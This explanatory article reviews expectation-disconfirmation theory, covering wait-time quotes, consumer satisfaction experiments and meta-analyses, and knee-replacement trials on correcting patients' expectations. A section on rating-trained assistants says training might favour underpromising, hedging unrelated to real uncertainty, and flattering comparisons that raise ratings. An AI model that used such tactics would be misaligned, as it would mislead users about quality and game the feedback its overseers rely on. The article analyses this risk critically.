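# Lowering user expectations to raise reported satisfaction

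## How expectations enter a satisfaction rating

People rate a product or service partly by comparing it with what they expected. Suppose two diners each wait twenty minutes for a table, after the host told one to expect ten minutes and the other thirty. The first sits down annoyed and the second sits down pleased, and the second may well give the restaurant a higher score. A restaurant that wants better scores can therefore either seat people faster or quote longer waits.

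Anyone whose work is rated by other people can try to raise the rating by lowering expectations, and that now includes AI systems. Companies that build chat assistants collect ratings from users and paid raters and train on them, so wording that earns higher ratings tends to become more common. This might include wording that lowers expectations, depending on how expectations affect ratings, a question consumer researchers took up in the 1960s. A low expectation can make a result look good by comparison, but it can also lead people to see the result as worse than it was.

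Managers have long acted on the first possibility. *The Psychology of Waiting Lines* (Maister, 1985) expresses it as S = P − E, where S is satisfaction, P is what the customer perceives and E is what the customer expected. Maister describes restaurants that quote a longer wait than they expect, so that guests who agree to wait are pleased to be seated early. Waiters who heard this story approved, because a guest who starts the meal in a good mood is easy to keep happy. *The clock is ticking* (Caruelle, Lervik-Olsen and Gustafsson, 2023) reports that Disney's parks overstate the waiting times on signs beside their rides for a similar reason.

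Caruelle and colleagues also measured the effect. They asked 301 people to imagine queueing at a grocery checkout, in some cases with an estimated wait on display. With an estimate, satisfaction with the wait averaged 82.5 on a 100-point scale when the queue moved five minutes faster than expected, 70.7 when the estimate was right, and 42.4 when the wait ran five minutes over. Beating the estimate thus raised satisfaction by about 12 points, and missing it lowered satisfaction by about 28. Without an estimate, a pleasant surprise had the larger effect, raising satisfaction by 23 points, while an unpleasant one lowered it by 12. The researchers trace this reversal to the people whose wait matched their expectation, who averaged 70.7 with a posted estimate and 57.0 without one, so an accurate estimate itself raised satisfaction. When the wait was shorter or longer than expected, posting an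 estimate changed the average score by less than three points.

These numbers don't show that a lower promise raises satisfaction, because the participants only imagined the queue. A companion experiment used real waits in an online customer-service chat, but the researchers varied the wait and made no promise. People who waited 92 seconds were happier than people who waited 237, perhaps partly because they waited less. To isolate the effect of a promise, an experimenter has to change the promise while keeping the service the same.

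### Expectation-disconfirmation theory

The academic version of Maister's formula comes from two papers by the marketing scholar Richard Oliver, published in 1977 and 1980. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, a reference page for researchers, lists them as the theory's origin. The theory has three components besides satisfaction. An expectation is what a user predicts, before use, about how well something will perform. Perceived performance is how well the user thinks it performed, which can differ from how well it actually performed. Disconfirmation is perceived performance minus expectation, so it is positive when the result beats the prediction and negative when it falls short.

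"Expectation" here always means a prediction. Some consumer studies use the word for what customers want or think they should get, which can differ from what they predict. A patient who hears that the doctor is running an hour late will predict an hour's wait but may still think the wait should be fifteen minutes. A low promise lowers the prediction but may not change what customers think they should get.

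Oliver took the mechanism from adaptation level theory, which holds that people judge an experience by its distance from a level set by past experience. Oliver used the prior expectation as that level and modeled satisfaction as the sum of the expectation and the disconfirmation that follows. Oliver's 1980 paper, *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, tested this model in a two-stage field study of flu vaccination, and the results supported it for both vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

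*Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* (Schiebler, 2019), a doctoral thesis that reviews several hundred studies, explains how expectations can cancel out of the formula for satisfaction. If disconfirmation is perceived performance minus expectation (P − E), and satisfaction is expectation plus disconfirmation, then satisfaction is E + (P − E), which is just P. The theory then predicts only that people like what they perceive to be good. Oliver avoided this by treating disconfirmation as a separate impression, unrelated to the earlier expectation, which researchers should measure by asking customers whether the product was better or worse than they expected. But Oliver also advised firms against raising expectations too high, and Schiebler points out that this advice makes sense only if expectations do affect disconfirmation.

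Most later researchers adopted the direct question anyway. Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck's meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (2025), drew on 168 studies, 125 of which measured disconfirmation this way, according to its appendix. Answers to the question correlate with satisfaction at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is much weaker evidence for promising less than it appears, because a customer who ticks "better than expected" may mean little more than "I liked it". The customer also answers after the event, and so compares the product with a remembered expectation, which the experience may have altered.

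### Contrast and assimilation

The argument for promising less relies on the contrast effect, in which a low expectation makes the same result look better by comparison. The assimilation effect works in the opposite direction. People perceive a result as closer to what they expected, so a low expectation makes it seem worse. For example, a diner who has heard that a restaurant's food is mediocre may enjoy the soup less than if they had heard nothing.

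Researchers have offered two main explanations of assimilation, and they differ on the case that matters here, a product that turns out better than expected. The older explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having evidence that one chose badly. A buyer whose new camera disappoints can reduce the discomfort by judging the camera more kindly, which moves the judgment up towards the high expectation. Schiebler notes that this explains only half of the effect. A buyer whose camera is better than expected has no such discomfort to reduce, so dissonance doesn't explain why they would rate it lower. If dissonance were the whole explanation, assimilation would partly offset the disappointment caused by overpromising but would not lower ratings after underpromising.

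In the other explanation, the user treats an expectation as a hypothesis and tests it with a bias towards evidence that confirms it. This bias applies to low expectations as well as high ones. Someone who has read that a translation tool makes clumsy mistakes will look for clumsy sentences, and will find some in a long enough text. This mechanism is therefore a greater risk than dissonance for a provider who is tempted to promise less.

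Initial expectations should also affect ratings more when quality is difficult to judge. According to Newcastle University's overview of the theory, people may rely on their initial expectations more than on performance when a technology is too complex to evaluate easily. Diners can time their wait for a table, so a host's estimate of thirty minutes won't convince them that a twenty-minute wait took thirty. But someone who hasn't read a contract can't easily tell whether a summary of it is good, and many of the things people ask of an AI assistant are closer to that summary. Experiments have produced conflicting results on which of the two effects is stronger.

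### A small model of the two effects

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows what the disagreement is about. Let Q be the true quality of the result, E the expectation, and w a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of assimilation. Perceived performance is then a mixture of quality and expectation:

P = (1 − w)Q + wE

Satisfaction depends on perceived performance, with weight a, and on disconfirmation, with weight c:

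S = aP + c(P − E)

The first term is there because people care about what they get as well as how it compares with what they expected. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, Tse and Wilton (1988) found that perceived performance directly influenced satisfaction, beyond the influence of expectations and disconfirmation. Maister's formula omits this term (it is the model with a = 0 and c = 1), so it oddly implies that terrible service satisfies anyone who expected worse. According to TheorizeIt, even someone who expects poor performance and gets exactly that is unlikely to be satisfied.

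Putting the first equation into the second and collecting terms gives:

S = (a + c)(1 − w)Q + [aw − c(1 − w)]E

Lowering the expectation raises satisfaction only if the bracket in front of E is negative, that is, if c(1 − w) is greater than aw. The left side is the gain from contrast. Assimilation shrinks this gain because lowering the expectation also lowers perceived performance, though by a smaller amount. The right side is the loss from perceiving a worse result.

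In this example, a = 1, c = 0.5, the result has a true quality of 7, and the provider lowers the user's expectation from 7 to 5.

| Strength of assimilation (w) | Expectation (E) | Perceived performance (P) | Disconfirmation (P − E) | Satisfaction (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.6 | +1.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 6.5 |

The cut raises satisfaction by 0.4 when assimilation is weak but lowers it by 0.5 when assimilation is stronger. For these weights, the effect changes sign at w = 1/3. In the last row, the customer would truthfully say that the product was better than expected but is less satisfied than a customer who expected a 7 and got it, so a pleasant surprise does not prove that the low promise helped.

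In the model, at w = 0.2, raising true quality by one point adds 1.2 points to satisfaction, while lowering the expectation by one point adds 0.2. Lowering expectations therefore has a small effect even where it works, but it is attractive because it takes almost no effort.

Real ratings are more complicated than this model. The checkout experiment suggests that c differs for good and bad surprises. The long-standing assimilation-contrast theory holds that people assimilate small gaps and exaggerate large ones, so w would fall as the gap widened. The model also omits customers who hear the low promise and go elsewhere, which is an important omission for a firm choosing what to promise.

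### Training an assistant on ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large body of writing, then tune it into an assistant, partly with human judgments of its answers. Some of these judgments are single-response ratings, in which a person scores one answer or conversation on its own, for example with a thumbs-up or a mark out of five. Others are side-by-side comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request.

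People cannot score the enormous number of answers that an assistant produces during training. Developers therefore often use the judgments they have to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a score. For comparisons, a common method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

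probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The developers fit the scores so that these probabilities match raters' choices. Then they adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

How much expectations affect a rating depends on its format. If a rater compares two answers and holds the same expectation E for both, E cancels out in the illustrative model, and the difference in satisfaction is (a + c)(1 − w) times the difference in true quality. A modest reputation therefore gives neither answer an advantage when both come from the same assistant. A caveat at the top of one answer could still have an effect, because it lowers the expectation for that answer alone, but the other answer beside it on the screen gives the rater another reference point to judge it against. A rater scoring a single response has no second answer to compare it with.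 Expectations probably have the most influence on a score given at the end of a long conversation, in which the assistant said early on what it would deliver and the user had time to adjust to that.

Developers train on ratings because ratings usually go up when answers get better, but other things raise them too. This may not matter much until a model is trained to get higher ratings. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that don't improve the answer. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If answers that open by setting low expectations happen to score slightly higher, training makes such openings more common, whether or not anyone intends this or the assistant has anything like a plan to manage its users. If raters mark those answers down, training makes the openings rarer.

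### Three ways to lower the bar

An assistant could lower the standard it has to meet in several ways, three of which recur in the evidence. One is hedging, which is wording that expresses doubt or limits commitment, whether or not the doubt is real, such as "this may not be right" or "you should check this with a lawyer". Much hedging is useful, because an assistant that is wrong one time in three on some kind of question ought to make that clear. Hedging becomes suspect when the amount no longer depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong.

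Underpromising means telling users to expect lower quality, a smaller scope or a longer wait than the provider has reason to expect. A coding assistant underpromises if it says a job will take two days when similar jobs have taken it an hour, or if it offers to fix a single function when it could readily fix the whole file.

The remaining behaviour comes after the work is done, when the assistant compares the finished result with a low standard. Suppose a program took forty seconds to run, the assistant's version takes twelve, and a well-known library would do the job in one. Describing the new version as "more than three times faster" is accurate, but it directs the user to the flattering comparison. This changes the reference point the user applies when judging the result, regardless of what they predicted before the work began.

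Underpromising differs from expectation correction, which is lowering an inflated expectation to an accurate one. Suppose a user expects a result worth 9 and the provider has good reason to forecast a 7. Telling the user to expect a 7 is correction, while telling them to expect a 5 is underpromising. The distinction can be less clear when the forecast is uncertain. A host who knows that most parties wait twenty minutes and a few wait thirty is being accurate if they say "it could be as long as thirty", but is underpromising if they say "it will be thirty".

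Underpromising is morally far from correcting an inflated expectation, because it leaves the user misinformed rather than better informed. But in the model, each point taken off the expectation changes satisfaction by the same amount, whether the point is above or below the honest forecast. A training process that uses only the rating therefore can't favour correction over underpromising. To tell them apart, someone has to know what the provider had reason to expect.

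## Early product experiments on overstated and understated quality

In the first widely known experiment on expectations and satisfaction, Cardozo (1965) asked people with high or low expectations to rate the same pen. As Schiebler recounts, among people who had put little effort into getting the pen, those who expected more rated it less favorably, which is a contrast effect. Among people who had put in more effort, high expectations went with higher ratings. Cardozo had predicted this reversal from cognitive dissonance, because people who work hard for a disappointing pen have more reason to persuade themselves that it is good.

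The pen in Cardozo's experiment was poor, so Cardozo mainly compared people with inflated expectations to people with realistic ones. The results support correcting inflated expectations, but a test of underpromising would have to compare people with accurate expectations to people who expect too little.

Olshavsky and Miller (1972) overstated the quality of a tape recorder to some participants and understated it to others. Overstatement led to more favorable ratings and understatement to less favorable ones, so ratings assimilated toward expectations in both directions. Dissonance does not easily explain the lower ratings after understatement, because people don't need to explain away a pleasant surprise. Those ratings fit better with the idea that people look for evidence of what they already believe.

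Olshavsky and Miller's participants, however, rated the recorder's quality, not their satisfaction with it. A low promise could make a product seem worse but still leave its buyer more satisfied, as in the illustrative model with weak assimilation. Whether a low promise raises the score may therefore depend on whether buyers rate the product's quality or their own satisfaction.

Two other experiments from the period, by Cohen and Goldberg (1970) and by Olson and Dover (1976), found no significant effect in either direction.

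### Four theories of the gap

In *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, Anderson (1973) compared four theories of what happens when a product differs from what people expected. Two were assimilation and contrast. The third, generalized negativity, holds that any mismatch is unpleasant and makes people like the product less. Someone who expects a plain biscuit and tastes ginger may dislike it, even if they normally like ginger biscuits. The fourth, assimilation-contrast theory, predicts assimilation when the gap is small and contrast when it is large.

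The table gives each theory's prediction for an understated product, compared with the rating it would get after an accurate description.

| Theory | Slightly understated | Greatly understated |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | Lower rating | Lower rating |
| Contrast | Higher rating | Higher rating |
| Generalized negativity | Lower rating | Lower rating |
| Assimilation-contrast | Lower rating | Higher rating |

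Slightly understating quality raises ratings only if contrast theory is right. If assimilation-contrast theory is right, a provider who slightly understates quality gets a worse rating than one who describes it accurately, and only a large understatement improves the rating.

Anderson, whose test product, like Cardozo's, was a pen, found that people could rate a product lower when it fell too far short of high expectations than when the gap was somewhat smaller. Pure assimilation can't explain this, because it predicts that higher expectations always help. Schiebler counts the experiment as evidence for assimilation-contrast theory, in which a modest exaggeration raises the rating and a gross one lowers it. This finding about exaggeration isn't enough to conclude that gross understatement raises ratings, especially as people may react more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones.

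Later results do not consistently support any one of the four. Schiebler reviews several studies that followed people as they started using new software at work. Venkatesh and Goyal (2010) studied 1,143 users and found generalized negativity, meaning that a gap between expectations and experience in either direction went with worse evaluations. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal found assimilation-contrast effects in 2011 and 2014, each time with 1,113 users. Brown and other colleagues (2008) studied 648 users of banking software and found that only the users' experience of the software mattered.

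### Oliver's flu study

From the late 1970s, most researchers stopped testing assimilation against contrast and began to study disconfirmation as a separate variable. Oliver's main reason was statistical. If researchers calculate disconfirmation by subtracting expectation from perceived performance, someone who expected a 6 and perceived an 8 always scores +2. The other two scores fully determine disconfirmation, so no analysis can separate the effects of the three. Asking people directly how performance compared with their expectations avoids this problem, because two people with the same 6 and the same 8 can give different answers.

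Oliver's study of flu vaccination, *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, used a model in which expectation sets a baseline and disconfirmation moves satisfaction up or down from it. Satisfaction then affects the person's attitude and intention to buy again. The results supported both parts of the model.

Measuring disconfirmation separately let Oliver treat it and expectation as two influences on satisfaction, with high expectations raising satisfaction directly. On this account, a clinic that talks down its vaccine lowers baseline satisfaction and has to make up the loss through pleasant surprise. Oliver did not test whether the surprise would make up the loss, because the field study only recorded the expectations people already had. People who expected a lot from the shot may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they trusted doctors.

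Direct questions may also change the satisfaction that the researcher is trying to explain, a drawback Schiebler takes from the methodologist Jeffrey Edwards. A customer asked whether a meal was better than expected must recall the expectation and compare the meal with it, which the customer might never have done otherwise.

### Schiebler's meta-analysis

The meta-analysis in Schiebler's 2019 thesis pools 183 samples with 46,228 people in total. These are the average correlations.

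| Measures compared | Average correlation | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation and satisfaction | 0.29 | 82 |
| Perceived performance and satisfaction | 0.65 | 76 |
| Disconfirmation and satisfaction | 0.60 | 113 |
| Expectation and perceived performance | 0.34 | 55 |
| Perceived performance and disconfirmation | 0.60 | 50 |
| Expectation and disconfirmation | 0.12 | 47 |

The first correlation is positive, meaning that people who expected more tended to be more satisfied. Schiebler concludes that people pull their ratings towards their expectations. If contrast were the stronger effect, the correlation would be negative.

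How much high expectations raise satisfaction is less certain, because the two can go together for other reasons. Good hotels have good reputations, so their guests expect more and also get more. Guests who enjoyed their stay may also later remember having expected to enjoy it. The correlation between expectations and satisfaction is 0.40 in surveys that measured both afterwards, but 0.27 in surveys that recorded expectations beforehand. In the 26 experiments it is 0.18, so expectations account for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. Even this figure does not isolate the effect of a promise, because Schiebler's definition of an experiment includes studies that varied only the product's performance.

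The average of 0.18 makes contrast a poor default assumption, but results vary considerably between studies, so contrast may still be the stronger effect in some situations.

### Why the 0.60 is weak evidence for promising less

Satisfaction correlates twice as strongly with disconfirmation as with expectation, which appears to favor low promises. Of the 113 studies, 110 found a significant positive relationship. The argument is that a lower expectation is easier to beat, and that people are more satisfied when a product beats their expectation.

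Suppose a hundred hotel guests all expect a 6, and their satisfaction depends only on how good the room is. Guests with good rooms will say that the stay was better than expected and that they are satisfied, while guests with bad rooms will say the opposite, so the two answers will match almost perfectly. If the hotel had led everyone to expect a 4, more guests would have said "better than expected", but none would have been more satisfied.

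The two questions often seem to measure much the same judgment. In 29 of the studies the correlation was at least 0.70, and in 11 it was at least 0.80, which is about what researchers hope to see between two measures of the same thing. The correlation was lower, at 0.48, where researchers calculated disconfirmation by subtraction instead of asking about it. Schiebler also checked for unpublished results and found that some very strong correlations seemed to be missing, whereas normally the weak ones are. Schiebler speculates that some researchers dropped their disconfirmation measure after finding they couldn't distinguish it from satisfaction.

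The other step in the argument is that lower expectations lead to more pleasant surprises. If so, expectation and disconfirmation should be negatively correlated. Schiebler predicted this but found a small positive correlation of 0.12. Reputation may partly explain the result, since people who expect a lot from good products often get even more. The surveys therefore don't rule out that lowering an expectation creates a pleasant surprise, but they offer little support for it.

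The averages also allow a rough check on contrast by itself. In the illustrative model, a higher expectation lowers satisfaction if perceived performance stays the same. The standard regression formula gives the effect of expectation with perceived performance held constant:

(0.29 − 0.65 × 0.34) / (1 − 0.34²) ≈ 0.08

Replacing 0.29 with the experiments' figure of 0.18 changes the result to about −0.05. Neither result is very reliable, because the correlations come from partly different sets of studies. But a strong contrast effect should produce a clearly negative result, and both are close to zero.

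Schiebler also ran an experiment that varied expectations and performance independently. The 269 participants played drugstore managers who chose products to stock, and their pay depended on how the products sold. After ten practice rounds, the experimenters set both the advance ratings and the result at random. The ratings appeared to come from ten earlier participants and ranged from nine thumbs up and one down to one up and nine down. The product then made or lost up to 1,000 units of money.

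The advance ratings strongly affected what participants expected, but hardly affected how satisfied they were. On a standardized scale, the effect of performance on satisfaction was 0.78, while the effect of expectation was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Low advance ratings didn't make a good result more pleasing or make it seem worse. Schiebler suggests that one reason may be that participants saw the result as an exact sum of money, such as a profit of 400, which is hard to misperceive.

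### Disappointment that people saw coming

Another objection to the theory is that people who expect something bad and get it are unlikely to be satisfied. TheorizeIt, citing Santos and Boote (2003), attributes this problem to using predictions as the standard of comparison.

Schiebler's drugstore experiment supports the objection. Among participants whose product did as they had predicted, satisfaction rose steeply with the level of the prediction. People who expected a large loss and made one were unhappy. Oliver's model can accommodate this result because a low expectation also means a low baseline, but Maister's simpler formula can't.

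Researchers responded by proposing other standards. Customers might compare a product with what they want from it, with the best it could be, with what would be fair for the price, or with similar products they have used before. Suppose a repair shop says a repaired phone may last only a month, and it lasts three. The phone has lasted longer than predicted, but an owner who wanted it to work for a year still has to buy another, and one who paid for a full repair may feel cheated.

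*A Desires-As-Standard Model of Consumer Satisfaction* treats desires as the main standard and divides overall satisfaction into satisfaction with the product and satisfaction with the information about it. *Revealing the Actual Roles of Expectations in Consumer Satisfaction* gives expectations a role in satisfaction with the information, and calls the empirical support for the standard theory weak. On this view, a phone's owner might be pleased with the phone but annoyed by the shop's low forecast, perhaps because they had already ordered a replacement. A low promise could therefore reduce overall satisfaction even when the product does better than promised.

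The evidence doesn't show that any one standard is right. In Schiebler's meta-analysis, satisfaction correlates at 0.60 with beating a prediction and at 0.63 with beating a desire or another standard of what ought to happen. The difference could easily be due to chance, and most of the questionnaires were too vague for Schiebler to tell which standard they meant. In studies that measured both kinds, models that included both explained satisfaction better than models with only one. One of these studies, *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, varied performance by distorting the sound of a record player. People probably use several standards at once, and a low promise may lower only one of them.

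### When customers can judge for themselves

The experiments conflict partly because some products are easier to judge than others. Schiebler cites work by Hoch and Ha (1986) in which advertising changed people's evaluations of a product only when their experience of it was ambiguous. Yi (1993) and Nyer (1996) also found stronger assimilation when the experience was ambiguous. The meta-analysis is consistent with this. Expectation and satisfaction correlate at 0.33 for services and 0.23 for products, and services such as haircuts or advice are usually harder to assess than products such as kettles. The extreme case is what economists call a credence good, such as a vitamin pill. Buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, so they have little to go on except what they believed beforehand.

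*When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* tests a more general version of this idea in three studies with over 4,000 customers. In its model, high expectations have two opposing effects. They make the service seem better, as a placebo makes a patient feel better, but they are also harder to meet. The placebo effect should weaken when customers are able or motivated to evaluate the service closely, because they then pay attention to what happens rather than relying on what they expected.

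The researchers first surveyed 327 cinema customers before and after a film. Expectations had less influence on satisfaction through perceived performance among people who were more able or motivated to evaluate. The researchers then manipulated both expectations and the ability to evaluate in a restaurant simulation with 129 participants and found similar results. Finally, they matched surveys of 3,704 airline customers with company data and found that the pattern extended to sales.

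*When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* advises firms to give a realistic or even understated forecast when customers can and will judge the service, and to raise expectations when they won't. Schiebler, who thinks assimilation is generally the stronger effect, advises firms to exaggerate modestly. The two recommendations conflict for products that are easy to judge. Weak assimilation removes the main drawback of promising less, but promising less raises satisfaction only if some contrast remains. *When Do Customers Get What They Expect?* assumes that some does, but in Schiebler's drugstore experiment, where performance was as easy to judge as it could be, low expectations made no detectable difference.

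Part of any gain may also come from the wording of the rating scale. Psychologists have found that people adjust words like "fast" to the kind of thing they are rating. Someone may call a cheap laptop fast, meaning fast for a cheap laptop. On a scale from "slow" to "fast", they may then rate it as high as an expensive one, or higher, even if they correctly estimate that it takes more seconds to start. Most satisfaction surveys use words, so low expectations can raise reported satisfaction without changing what the customer perceives.

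## Knee surgery: lowering expectations by correcting them

Knee replacement is a useful test of whether lowering expectations raises satisfaction, because patients usually expect too much from it. The operation relieves most of the pain but rarely gives people a normal knee. In *The role of patient expectations in predicting outcome after total knee arthroplasty*, Mannion, Kämpfen and colleagues (2009) asked 112 patients at a Zurich hospital what they expected before surgery and how they were doing two years after it. Of these patients, 85% expected to have no pain, but only 43% were pain-free. About half (52%) expected no limits on their everyday activities, but only 20% had none.

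Roughly one patient in five is less than fully satisfied with a new knee, and many surgeons blame unmet expectations. *The EKSPECT study* (Tolk, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which patients with unmet expectations were up to ten times as likely to be dissatisfied. But as in the consumer surveys, unmet expectations may just be a sign of a worse result. Nearly all of Mannion's patients expected little or no pain, so the gap between expected and actual pain closely tracked the actual pain (absolute correlation 0.93).

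### The EKSPECT trial

Tolk and colleagues designed a trial that changed what patients were told to expect but not their surgery. All 204 patients, at a Dutch teaching hospital, were due to attend the usual class, which covers the operation and the first six weeks of recovery. A randomly assigned half were also offered a 30-minute module on what to expect after a year. Patients knew that the study compared two classes, but not how the classes differed.

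The module told patients to expect a clear improvement but probably not a normal knee. Most people get substantial pain relief, though some pain often remains. More than 90% find daily activities easier, but about 80% can't kneel or squat without symptoms, and only 43% return to high-impact sports. The lecturer also explained how age, weight, other illnesses and the state of the knee before surgery affect the result. The researchers based this content on published studies, a survey of Dutch knee surgeons and their own clinic's experience, so the module was a serious attempt to correct expectations.

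The researchers measured expectations with a survey of 19 items, such as pain, stairs and kneeling. Patients stated how much improvement they expected on each item, which gave a total score from 0 to 100. A year after surgery, they filled in the same survey again, this time stating how much they had improved. Tolk's doctoral thesis includes these results, which the team published in a journal in 2021.

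| Measure | Usual class | Usual class plus module |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation before the class | 72.4 | 69.1 |
| Expectation after the class | 72.8 | 62.8 |
| Result reported after 12 months, same scale | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Expectations met or exceeded | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Very satisfied (at least 8 out of 10) | 58.5% | 69.9% |
| Pain during activity, 0–10 (median) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Difficulty with movement, 0–100 (median) | 27.5 | 28.6 |

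The module lowered expectations by about seven points on average, and the usual class did not change them. Patients in the module group then got almost exactly the results they had forecast, while those in the usual class had been about 11 points too optimistic.

More of the module group's expectations were met, but that doesn't show whether anyone was happier. It follows almost automatically from lower expectations and similar results. Kneeling is the clearest example. On a scale where 4 means back to normal, the module group expected 1.9 and reported 1.6, while the other group expected 2.7 and reported 1.7. The two groups could kneel about equally well, but 73% of the module group had their expectation met or exceeded, compared with 38% of the other group.

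The satisfaction scores are relevant to that, but less conclusive. The share of very satisfied patients was 11.4 percentage points higher with the module, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 25.2, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was sized to detect a 20-point rise and could easily miss a smaller one.

Among patients who attended their class, Tolk reports a larger and statistically significant difference, 74.4% against 56.9%. But the thesis gives the first figure as 61 of 86 patients, which is 70.9%, not 74.4%. If those counts are right, the difference is 14 points and the confidence interval just includes zero. Tolk concludes that the module raised satisfaction. It probably did, but this trial alone is not strong evidence.

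If satisfaction did rise, better knees don't seem to be the reason, since pain, physical function and general health were all very similar in the two groups after a year. A contrast effect would produce this pattern. There is no sign of assimilation, because patients who expected less did not report a worse result, but the trial was too small to rule it out. The margin of error on the difference in reported results is about seven points either way, and the difference would have been only about five if patients' perceptions had moved halfway towards the lower forecast.

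The module may also have pleased patients for reasons unrelated to contrast. It gave them an extra half-hour to ask questions, and the comparison group got nothing in its place. Some patients may have appreciated a surgeon being frank with them. A fairer comparison would have given the other group an extra session on another topic.

### A second trial, in which patients also reported less pain

OrthoEvidence's *Preoperative Expectation Education Improves TKA Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes a similar trial of total knee arthroplasty (TKA), or knee replacement, that Nam and colleagues published in 2023. The trial enrolled 172 patients and again added a module on realistic expectations to the standard education. The result was clearer than EKSPECT's. More than a year after surgery, 83.3% of the module group were satisfied, compared with 65.0% of those who received only the standard education.

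Nam's module group also reported less pain and stiffness at six months, along with better general physical and mental health. This makes the satisfaction result harder to interpret, because the module may have changed more than how patients judged their knees. Patients who expect some lasting soreness may worry less about it and keep up their exercises, which could reduce their pain. Or they may be as sore as everyone else but rate it as mild because they had expected worse. A pain questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference in pain could also be due to chance, since the trial compared many outcomes at three points in time, and EKSPECT found no difference in pain after a year.

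Lowering expectations may change only the satisfaction score, and patients' own reports of the result are not a fully independent way to check this. Physical measurements would help, and OrthoEvidence lists no improvement in the knee's range of motion. But measurements can miss what patients care about. Tolk tested a set of timed tasks, such as walking, and found them highly reliable but almost unrelated to how well patients thought they could function.

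The benefit appeared to be greatest in patients with signs of central sensitization, a condition in which the nervous system amplifies pain. Among the quarter of patients who scored highest on a questionnaire for it, 15 of the 16 who had the module were satisfied, compared with 12 of the 19 who did not have it. *Centrally sensitized patients undergoing total knee arthroplasty* (2022) found that such patients expect more from surgery than others do, although their improvement is limited. They may therefore have more to gain from having their expectations corrected. But the comparison involves only 35 people, and a few different answers would have changed it considerably.

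Educating patients does not always raise their satisfaction. OrthoEvidence's *eLearning tool not associated with increase in met patient expectations* summarizes a 2018 trial in which 416 knee patients learned about the operation either from an online tool or in the usual way. A year later the groups did not differ in satisfaction or in how often their expectations had been met. A module is unlikely to raise satisfaction through expectations unless it changes them, and general education about an operation may not do that. Teaching patients about the later months of recovery can change their expectations. OrthoEvidence's *Education about the first 12 months of recovery after TJR can reduce high expectation* describes a 2008 trial with 320 hip and knee patients, in which a module on the first year lowered expectations to about the level of the surgeons' own.

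### Patients who expect more often do better

Lowering patients' expectations could also make their recovery worse. Patients who expect to recover well may be less anxious and more willing to do their exercises, and a placebo effect may ease their pain.

Some observational studies are consistent with this concern. Barlow, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of expectation on satisfaction in total knee replacements*, reviewed four studies that recorded expectations before surgery. In two of them, patients who had expected to be free of pain scored better afterwards on pain, or on pain and function combined. In one of these two, which followed 598 patients in several countries, those who had expected to manage without a walking aid also had better function a year later. Only one of the four, Mannion's, found a link between expectations and satisfaction, and in that study patients who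 expected more were more satisfied.

The simplest explanation is that patients partly know their own prospects. Someone with a strong heart and one bad joint has good reason to expect more than someone whose hips and back also hurt. In Mannion's study, the link between expectations and satisfaction disappeared once the analysis included patients' actual pain and function two years after surgery. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because if optimism reduces pain, adjusting for pain hides part of optimism's effect.

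A randomized trial avoids this problem, because the two groups should have similar prospects. EKSPECT left one group expecting ten points less than the other and found no sign of harm. But its module lowered expectations only to about the level of the actual results, so the trial did not test what happens to patients who expect less than they are likely to get. Discouragement is a greater worry for those patients. Tolk and colleagues took this risk seriously and aimed for "optimistic realism", and Tolk suggests that some patients probably need their expectations raised.

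Mannion's results also suggest that surgeons have less to gain from lowering expectations than they might hope. Only 47% of the patients had as little pain as they had expected, and only 30% were as free of limitations. Yet 90% were satisfied or very satisfied, and 93% said they would definitely or probably choose the surgery again. Most had been in moderate or severe pain before surgery, and for many a large improvement seems to have mattered more than falling short of what they had expected.

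### Why correcting is different from understating

An accurate forecast is useful even if it doesn't raise satisfaction, because it helps patients decide whether to have surgery. A carpet fitter who learns that most people can't kneel comfortably on a new knee might postpone the operation, or go ahead and start looking for other work. A hospital that dropped the module because satisfaction scores hadn't improved would lose most of the module's value.

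EKSPECT's module came rather late to help patients decide whether to have surgery. They took it a median of 16 days before the operation, after they had agreed to it and had a date. They could still prepare themselves and their households, but backing out at that stage is hard. The information would have been more useful at the appointment where they made the decision.

An understated forecast damages that decision. Suppose a patient mainly wants to walk to the shops without pain, and the surgeon thinks surgery will very likely achieve this but calls it a coin toss. If the patient goes ahead, they will probably be delighted and may give a ten, but if they decide the odds don't justify an operation, they may spend years in pain that surgery would have relieved. A surgeon might also understate the odds for kinder reasons, such as steering someone away from a painful operation with little chance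 of success. The patient would still be deciding on false information, when the surgeon could have given an honest forecast and advised against the operation.

As in the illustrative model, the satisfaction score can't distinguish between the two practices. Suppose EKSPECT had included another group, whom the lecturer persuaded to expect a result of about 53. If lowering expectations from 73 to 63 makes more patients very satisfied, lowering them to 53 might increase that number again, and more expectations would be met. The hospital would appear to be improving its education on both measures, although it had begun to mislead people.

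Comparing forecasts with outcomes would show the difference. Patients in all three groups would report a result of around 62, so expectations are about 11 points too high after the usual class, about right after the module, and nine points too low in the invented group. Comparing item by item helps, because errors can cancel out in a total. After the real module, patients' average expectation for driving or using public transport fell to 2.4 out of 4, and the average result was 2.8. The module may therefore have overcorrected on that item, though the survey counts "does not apply" as zero, which makes such averages unreliable.

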